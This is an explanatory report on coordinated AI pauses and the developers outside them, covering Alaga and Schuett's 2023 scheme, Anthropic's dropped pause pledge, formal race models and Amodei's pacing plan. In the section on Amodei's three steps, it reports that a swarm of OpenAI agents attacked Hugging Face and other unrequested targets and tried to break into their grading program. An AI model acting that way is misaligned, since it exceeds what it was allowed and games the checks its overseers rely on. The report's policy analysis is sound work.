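# Developers outside coordinated AI pauses: Chinese companies, open-weight releasers and new entrants

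## How evaluation-triggered pauses work and who stays outside them

An evaluation-triggered pause is a halt to specified training, deployment and publication that begins when an AI model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. These tests, which developers call dangerous capability evaluations, check, for example, whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, find exploitable flaws in software, or manipulate people. If other developers of similar models also stop, the halt becomes a coordinated pause. Proposals for such pauses concern companies at or near the frontier, the capability level of the most advanced models at a given time. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

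A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that keep training. In a coordinated pause, the developers that have accepted the pause rules, called participants, share the delay, but non-participants can keep training. A developer may be a non-participant because it refused the rules, the others left it out, or it arrived after they had settled the terms. How much a pause achieves depends heavily on what non-participants do while it lasts.

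### The 2023 scheme

The reference case is *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some months earlier, an open letter had called for a general moratorium on the largest training runs. The proposal differs mainly in its trigger, since development pauses only when a particular model fails a particular set of tests, and pauses again each time one does. The idea had some expert support, with 93% of 51 surveyed experts agreeing that leading AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not mention competitors, on whom the proposal also places a duty.

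It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, usually with outside help.
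5. Developers resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The pause covers four activities:

- Development. Current training runs stop and scheduled ones wait. This includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.
- Deployment. The developer does not release the failed model or similar ones.
- Access. The developer restricts the use of similar models that customers already have.
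- Publication of related research, which might let someone else build an equivalent quickly. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should also stop doing the research.

Other companies could learn of a failure by email, by public announcement, or through an auditor, an industry body or a regulator. They would then stop work on models similar to the failed one and continue the rest. How much work they could continue depends on what counts as "similar", which the scheme leaves largely undefined. Alaga and Schuett suggest architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria but leave the measure to later research. They also set no threshold for failing. They want a very high one because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want no dangerous model to fall below it, and they admit that they do not know how to balance the two.

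During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, and tries to make it safer through further training. It then adds release controls, such as giving users access in stages. To resume, a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause. Someone also has to decide whether it has passed. If each company decides for itself, those whose models did not fail will probably want to restart first.

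Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of evaluation-triggered pauses, which differ in whom they bind. Voluntary pausing binds nobody and relies on public pressure. A pausing agreement is a contract that binds the developers that sign it. A mutual auditor binds the developers that hire the same outside evaluator and promise to stop when it tells them to. A legislature can also enact pausing requirements, which bind every frontier developer within its jurisdiction.

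Alaga and Schuett see the mutual auditor as close to the best compromise between what is desirable and what is achievable, and think legal requirements should eventually follow. The choice matters for outsiders because only legislation can bind a developer that has agreed to nothing, and national legislation is hard to enforce abroad.

### Three kinds of outsider

Chinese developers are the outsiders that come up most often in American debate, but at least one has made a public promise about pausing. Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM family of models, was one of sixteen companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Tech companies join to make commitment to safety at AI Seoul Summit* (Chadwick, 2024) reports that the signatories promised to pause models or systems if they could not reduce the risks. However, no regulator or court has authority over both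 Zhipu and Anthropic, so none can order both to stop or punish whichever one cheats. If the United States enacted pausing requirements tomorrow, Zhipu could keep training in Beijing without breaking any law that binds it there.

Open-weight releasers are developers that publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone can run or modify it. The French company Mistral has done this with many of its models. The main difficulty is that nobody can recall a published model. Jurisdiction is a smaller problem for Mistral, which also signed in Seoul and operates under European law. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that passes customers' requests to the model, can cut off that access within minutes. Copies of published weights stay on other people's machines, and those people can keep training them. Restricting access,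 one of the four activities in the scheme, therefore becomes impossible, and the halt on development binds the original developer but not anyone who downloaded its work.

New entrants can fall outside an agreement because they did not exist when it was signed. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, began work in 2025, after Alaga and Schuett wrote and after the sixteen companies signed in Seoul. Nothing suggests that it is hostile to coordination. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, and wrote there that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily. Schulman had earlier co-founded OpenAI, which illustrates how readily expertise moves from an established company to one that no earlier agreement covers.

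Whether a law would cover such a company depends on the law's threshold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed federal legislation in November 2026 that would apply only to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* noted that he gave no figure for computing power or capability and left a regulator to set the threshold. The regulator would therefore decide whether the rules cover start-ups and open-source developers.

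The three categories overlap. Zhipu is Chinese and publishes the weights of its main models, and a new Chinese start-up that did the same would belong to all three. It still helps to separate the problems, because a remedy for one can leave another unsolved. If the US and China created a joint inspectorate with power over both countries' developers, it could stop Zhipu's next training run but could do nothing about GLM weights that people had already downloaded. If Zhipu instead stopped publishing weights, its future models could be recalled, but only by Zhipu or the Chinese state.

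### Why outsiders matter to the design

Alaga and Schuett concede that under the voluntary version, a single developer who does not participate "might be enough to cause severe harm", though they still think partial compliance is better than none. The same worry applies to the contractual versions, since a contract does not bind a company that never signed it. How much one outsider matters depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is that somebody uses a model to make a pathogen, one available model may be enough, even if every other developer pauses. If harm grows with the number of models in use or the speed of the whole field, a partial pause removes some of the risk, and how much it removes depends on how capable the outsiders are.

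The scheme's position on open weights follows from its access rule. Because a developer cannot withdraw a published model, Alaga and Schuett tell participants not to open-source frontier models and to offer them through an API instead. They add that the vast majority of models are not frontier models and that publishing the others is often valuable. The rule still creates outsiders, because a company whose business depends on publishing its best models would have to stop doing so to join, at least once those models reached the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up less by joining.

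The definition of a frontier model creates a less obvious problem. Alaga and Schuett borrow theirs from earlier work on evaluations, which defines it as a model that comes close to, or exceeds, the average capability of the most capable existing models, and that differs from others in scale, design or mix of abilities. This standard rises as the leading models improve. A company well behind the leaders falls outside the scheme, so no one would ask it to stop. If the leaders then pause, the standard stops rising while the company keeps developing its models. Given enough time, it will build a frontier model during the pause without ever having agreed to stop. Whether any real company could do so depends on the lag, the time between a leader first reaching a capability level and a given follower reaching it.

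Outsiders also affect whether anyone joins. A pause could cost a company millions or billions of dollars in revenue, and Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept that risk only if, among other conditions, their main competitors take part, though even that might not be enough. In a variant with several competing auditors, a developer that lags behind might want to abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up. Leaders also have a reason to raise a false alarm, because it would delay their rivals.

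Participants have few ways to put pressure on a company that stays out. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, so Alaga and Schuett advise participants not to retaliate against non-participants. The public could still demand that a developer that skipped the tests stop once others had stopped. Alaga and Schuett also suggest pressing cloud companies to write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power during a pause. This would affect only outsiders that rent their machines from a cooperating company.

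In 2023 they judged that the risk of Chinese companies catching up during a pause was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short to matter and American chip controls to be effective, and they thought that fear of the Communist Party gave Chinese firms less incentive to build frontier language models. All three reasons rest on the state of the industry in 2023, so the judgment is weaker if any of them no longer holds.

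### Pausing, pacing and the position in December 2026

Company leaders in 2026 have mostly talked about pacing, which means slowing the rate of capability improvement without stopping it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The July staff statement likewise asks the American government to support tools for pacing. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

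OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. A company that reached a threshold without that proof would have to stop there, which is in effect a pause. Unlike the 2023 scheme, however, the proposal does not require other companies to stop when one company fails a test.

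No evaluation-triggered pause agreement between developers is publicly known to be in force as of early December 2026. Companies have instead decided individually to pause or delay training. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and it complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the company is continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic's scaling policy committed it in 2023 to pause if a model failed its tests, but the policy never bound other developers, and Anthropic weakened the pledge in February 2026.

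Existing collective commitments stop short of a pause rule. The Seoul promises concern each company's own models. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September now has deadlines for internal controls, auditors and board committees, but none of those reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets a condition under which anyone must stop.

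The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Even if the allegation is true, no test triggers the slowdown it describes.

The lawsuit shows why a company might hesitate to sign a real agreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former U.S. antitrust officials doubt that safety cooperation needs a special exemption. A 2014 government policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats offers a model for exchanging technical warnings, which would help with the notification step of a coordinated pause. It does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still posed that question to its contributors as a hypothetical on 17 November.

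## The case that a partial pause hands the lead to less careful developers

The main objection to pausing while others keep training is that companies cautious enough to stop would lose their lead to less careful developers, who would build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic has made this argument in the most detail, to explain why it dropped its own pause pledge.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

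In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability level had its own required safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception for reckless rivals, and Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how it widened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness made a catastrophe imminent. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government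 to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others moved ahead without them, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

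The company now separates its own commitments, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It has committed to keep its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, publish a risk report every three to six months, and maintain a public list of safety goals. Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation.

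Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

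Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation that worries it most, in which a close competitor has poor safeguards. The matching promise depends on evidence about all competitors, so a single careless developer with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from it. That developer could be a Chinese company or an American start-up that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the policy.

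### Others who make the argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a franker account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he never thought it good for responsible developers to slow down alone. He also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together but each gains by defecting. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier, which he does not name, would see another's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

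Karnofsky's other reasons concern the tests that would trigger a pause. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing in this zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

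He also found that the promise distorted Anthropic's own risk assessment. Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but the same pressure would apply to any pause triggered by developers' evaluations of their own models.

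In June 2026 Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors with little human input. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes its view that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic expected to pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its conditions, which are that several well-resourced labs, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Anthropic objects to partial pauses because without these conditions a bad actor might "jump ahead in secret", according to a passage that Slashdot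 reproduced.

American officials make a related argument about China. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dario Amodei, who favours slowing down, said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might not do the same.

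Johnson's argument, unlike Anthropic's, does not depend on Chinese developers being careless. He fears losing a national security advantage, which would matter even if Chinese labs tested their models thoroughly. He also said that American companies could slow down if they wanted to. But if a mandatory moratorium would lose the lead, so would a voluntary slowdown of the same length by the same companies.

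### The four claims behind the argument

The argument that a partial pause makes the world less safe depends on four claims:

1. Other developers continue when some pause.
2. The developers that continue are less careful.
3. Those that pause lose influence and the ability to do safety research.
4. These losses outweigh the danger that the pause avoids.

A pause may itself affect whether other developers continue. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky thinks it would make the company "look deluded and over-alarmist" in the current political climate and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone stop, so a company that wants this should stay in the lead. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in other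 circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise one. OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most capable models in September is the closest test so far, and no agreement to join the pause followed.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, offers a different objection. He argues that if the lab with the best model agreed not to use it to build frontier AI, while everyone else had access to it, the frontier would by definition not advance. Howard opposes slowing down, but his point is that Anthropic has an easy way to start if it wants to. The frontier would stay where it is only until another lab overtook the leader, and other labs could use the leader's model to improve their own. Catching up would take longer if the leader were far ahead, so Howard's objection is strongest in that case.

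The claim that other developers are less careful has the least evidence. Anthropic does not compare developers' precautions. It says it will often lack the information to judge whether its promises about competitors apply, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards. He uses this to explain why Anthropic does not promise more, but it also makes it harder to be confident that competitors are less careful. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. If Anthropic stopped, the most capable remaining developer would set the pace, and it might not be the one with the weakest protections.

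In the claim's defence, a written framework does not prove much about how careful a developer is, and Karnofsky expects a company that adopted one for show to abandon it once it became a burden. Also, if two developers get the same alarming test result and only one stops, the one that continues is probably less careful. This second point does not apply to a developer whose models have not failed a test, since it has had no reason to stop.

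A developer can continue its safety research during a pause. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, developers pause in order to make the failed model safe. Anthropic's worry makes more sense for a long pause, after which its models would be out of date and its customers might have left. It would probably lose influence over regulation too. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that AI developers already follow than untried ones, and a company outside the race has fewer current practices to show them. But he is arguing against a very long pause. He thought meeting the old policy's highest security requirements could have meant stopping "potentially for years". Alaga and Schuett expected pauses to be short, and his argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks.

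The last claim requires someone to weigh these losses against the danger of continuing. If other companies have equally capable models, one more adds little risk, which was Anthropic's reasoning in version 2. But every developer can reason this way, and the small additions together make up the total risk. The company doing the weighing also gains from continuing. Williams and Freund note that the old escape clause gave the company an incentive to argue that the added risk was small, even when it was not. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must approve any risk report that relies partly on this reasoning. That helps, although Anthropic still makes the estimate.

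### What race models add

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races, which can show how much of the argument follows from competition alone. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

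If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more cautious, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead falls to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that extra teams, greater enmity and more information about capabilities can each increase the danger.

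This fits Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead, but it gives less support to the idea that a leader makes things worse by dropping out. In this model, carelessness comes from having a close rival, not from a company's character. If the leader withdraws, the second team takes over, and its safety depends on its lead over the third. The danger rises if the remaining teams are close together and falls if the new leader is further ahead than the old one was.

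The economist Li Gan gives a more detailed numerical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The safety share stays at 5%, and each lab chooses one fixed share for capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but only one lab wins the commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the danger its speed adds but keeps all of the advantage of arriving early.

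Gan's main inputs are assumptions. He takes a period of 18 months at full speed and a 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

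Gan then makes one lab slow down and lets the other two respond:

| Capability research share of the slower lab | Rivals' share | Catastrophe probability if it slows alone | Catastrophe probability if all labs do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (the common rule's share) | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow only partly, even when one lab almost stops. By Gan's formulas, cutting the rivals' research share from 50% to 35% delays them by only about two months. The lab that almost stopped arrives about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. These results support the claims that others continue and that a lab loses its position if it holds back for the whole period.

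In this model, the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 57% when one lab slows alone, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. About four-fifths of the fall in cumulative hazard comes from the slower lab's own research, and the rest from its rivals' response.

The result depends on leaving out what Anthropic worries about most. The labs in Gan's model are equally careful, and one lab's safety research does not help another. The danger also ends with the model's single period, so who wins does not affect safety. A lone slowdown would raise the risk only if it made the remaining labs more dangerous, for example because they sped up or lost access to the slower lab's safety research.

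In some versions of Gan's model, rivals may speed up in response to a slowdown. When one lab slows slightly in a level race among three, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times that value. In Gan's main case it is exactly three times, which is the three-lab threshold. New entrants could therefore make a small slowdown more likely to backfire.

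The percentages are also sensitive to the starting probability. If it is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%. Below about 12%, labs do not spend half their computing power on capability research, however strong the contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though for less specific scenarios. Gan calls his numbers illustrative.

Gan's model is weak evidence about rivals abroad because it covers only a domestic industry. One could treat one of the three labs as Chinese, but it would have the same computing power, prize and share of the danger as the American labs. A real Chinese lab might have fewer chips, and its government might value national position more than commercial profit. Gan also restrains one lab while two race. He does not calculate the reverse, in which most of the leaders stop and one outsider continues, although that case is closest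 to a partial coordinated pause.

### Whether the argument excuses everyone

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects that pointing to worse competitors will become "a basically universal excuse to go forward". He notes that a clause in Anthropic's old policy allowed it to follow a reckless rival across a threshold, while the new policy lets it cross first. He also thinks endorsing the logic of a race makes others less willing to accept the disadvantages of restraint.

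The criticism is strong because every company that uses the argument can be sincere. Each can see that the others are continuing and believe that it is the most careful. They would then all keep going, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. Each company's decision to continue also becomes evidence that the others can use to justify continuing.

Karnofsky replies that dropping the promise does not commit Anthropic to going ahead whatever the risk. He would not want it to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to think admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise the company would probably have broken. Even Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", though he wants Anthropic held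 to account for having made the promise.

Anthropic's position differs from a universal excuse because the company names conditions under which it would stop: a clear lead, strong safeguards at every competitor, or a verified pause by the others. Its weakness is that Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether the first two hold. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation that would solve it. Amodei's call for federal legislation in November partly meets that point.

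Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's current delay in training its next flagship model is probably too short to qualify.

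## The case that leading developers can slow down together and keep their lead

Anthropic's current policy allows for a delay while the company has a clear lead. Some people who want AI development to slow down apply the same reasoning to the leading American companies as a group. If these companies are well ahead of everyone else, they can use part of their lead to make their models safer and still be ahead, even if outsiders don't join. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives this some support, because the leader in it chooses more safety as its lead grows.

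### The 2023 reply to the worry about China

Alaga and Schuett made an early version of the argument, calling the worry about Chinese companies catching up "overblown". Their three reasons were short pauses, American chip controls and weak Chinese incentives to build frontier models. Some of these have held up better than others.

The expectation that pauses will be short fits what companies have done so far, such as Anthropic's two-month training delay. But the 2023 scheme could trigger several short pauses in a year, which together could shrink a lead as much as one long pause would. Alaga and Schuett also think extra time for safety research may be one of the main benefits of pausing, and a pause too short for Chinese companies to catch up may be too short for much research.

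Dario Amodei, who advocates slowing down, hopes for "an extra year or two", whereas ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. But one signatory of the July statement on pacing, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, which would use up a lead more gradually than a halt.

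The export controls remain, and Chinese developers are short of chips, but they have built models close to the frontier anyway.

The claim about incentives has held up worst. It rested mainly on Chinese companies' fear of the Communist Party, but any such fear did not stop them from developing advanced AI. Sixteen months after Alaga and Schuett wrote, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes an industry that now includes the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as well as start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu.

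Chinese AI companies have mixed commercial incentives. Most of them publish their best models for free, which makes it hard to earn money, and 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But free models spread widely. Chinese models accounted for 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Fortune figures cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). American and European companies, including Airbnb and Siemens, have experimented with Chinese models.

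A narrower version of the claim may still be true. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it builds up chip production, and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. On this account, the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or they would worry more about the lag. A country that thought this way would want good models but not care much whether they were the best, and might not rush to overtake the Americans if they slowed down. However, this argument infers beliefs from behaviour, and a country short of chips might have to behave this way whatever it believed. It also predates the events that changed Amodei's mind about slowing down.

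### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable AI. He compares using a pause to make those models safer to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2023, by contrast, Alaga and Schuett expected safety research during a pause to be particularly valuable because researchers could work on real models that posed real dangers. Amodei accepts that reasoning for the models of 2026, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

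Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

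His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

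The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, access badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as a company's own risk assessment staff. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They matter to a joint slowdown because a company cannot otherwise tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for the other companies.

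The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that, for the second step, Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree to limit the rate of progress. He also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, and in November he followed up with proposals for legislation.

Agreements with China could start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then extend to testing models for acute risks before release, and later to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The most ambitious would be a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance is hard to verify. According to Kumari, he wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that breaking it would not give a country an existential military advantage.

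### Why slowing down at home needs a wider lead

Agreement with China may take years, so companies in democracies would have to slow down without it for some time. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei warns that if China took the lead, projects associated with the Communist Party would run the risks of uncontrolled AI that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he argues, those projects could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The companies can therefore slow down only by the size of their lead.

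This makes the lead a kind of budget, and anything that enlarges it pays for a longer slowdown. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's aim of keeping the lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". He proposes three kinds of measure:

- Limits on computing power. The US and its allies would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and close off remote access to data centres abroad.
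- Action against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, which lets a follower reproduce much of a leader's progress cheaply. Amodei wants penalties for it.
- Protection of model weights. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model could wipe out the lead at once.

At least on paper, the US can slow down and widen its lead at the same time, because each of these measures slows the follower and none requires the leader to go faster. The New Indian Express describes asking for both as an unresolved tension. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could also give both countries more room to negotiate limits later.

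Others had already argued that a large lead is safer than a small one. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution. A 2026 policy paper by Anthropic called for a "commanding lead" by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race. In January, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In his September essay, he goes further and wants to use part of the lead to slow down.

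ChinaTalk argues that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. Chinese developers distill American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the leaders slow down or hold back releases, the followers have less to copy and may slow down too. mtslive's *America First* makes a similar suggestion about foreign open-weight models but calls it speculation.

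### Who endorsed the plan

By the evening of the day the essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly backed it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), which also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that the company had been discussing it for weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A week before the essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards.

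Most of these endorsements came with no commitments. Altman's was the exception, because OpenAI also agreed to admit independent evaluators, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That commitment matches the first step. The companies have announced no agreement on the second step, which is the one that would slow developers down.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models, publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. He has also lobbied the White House to let Nvidia sell chips to China, sales that Amodei's plan would restrict. The plan needs help from the US and Chinese governments, and neither offered it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* quotes President Trump's reply, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his claim that only China was happy about what he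 called a conspiracy against AI. China's Foreign Ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's technological development, and the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality.

### Whether a lead can buy time for safety

American companies can use their lead over China for safety work only if they slow down together. Anthropic, for example, might be six months ahead of DeepSeek but much less far ahead of OpenAI. If it spent six months working only on safety while the others continued as usual, it would at worst be level with DeepSeek, but OpenAI would have passed it long before then. Slowing down together requires an agreement among competitors, which antitrust law may forbid. An embedded evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping such an agreement but cannot create one.

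Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm within six to twelve months, but he expects his measures to widen the lead over three to five years. The companies would therefore have roughly their current lead during the period that worries him most. If that lead is about seven months, it would cover perhaps half of the extra year or two he hopes for, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

The value of a pause also depends on how the companies use the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says safe development needs progress in safety research, good evaluation of risks, and restraint in building capabilities. A lead lets companies hold back without falling behind, but they still have to do the research. Amodei's suggested uses for the time include better alignment with human values, more testing,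 and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Alaga and Schuett point out that some safety techniques also make models more capable. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and capping the capability gains it may produce.

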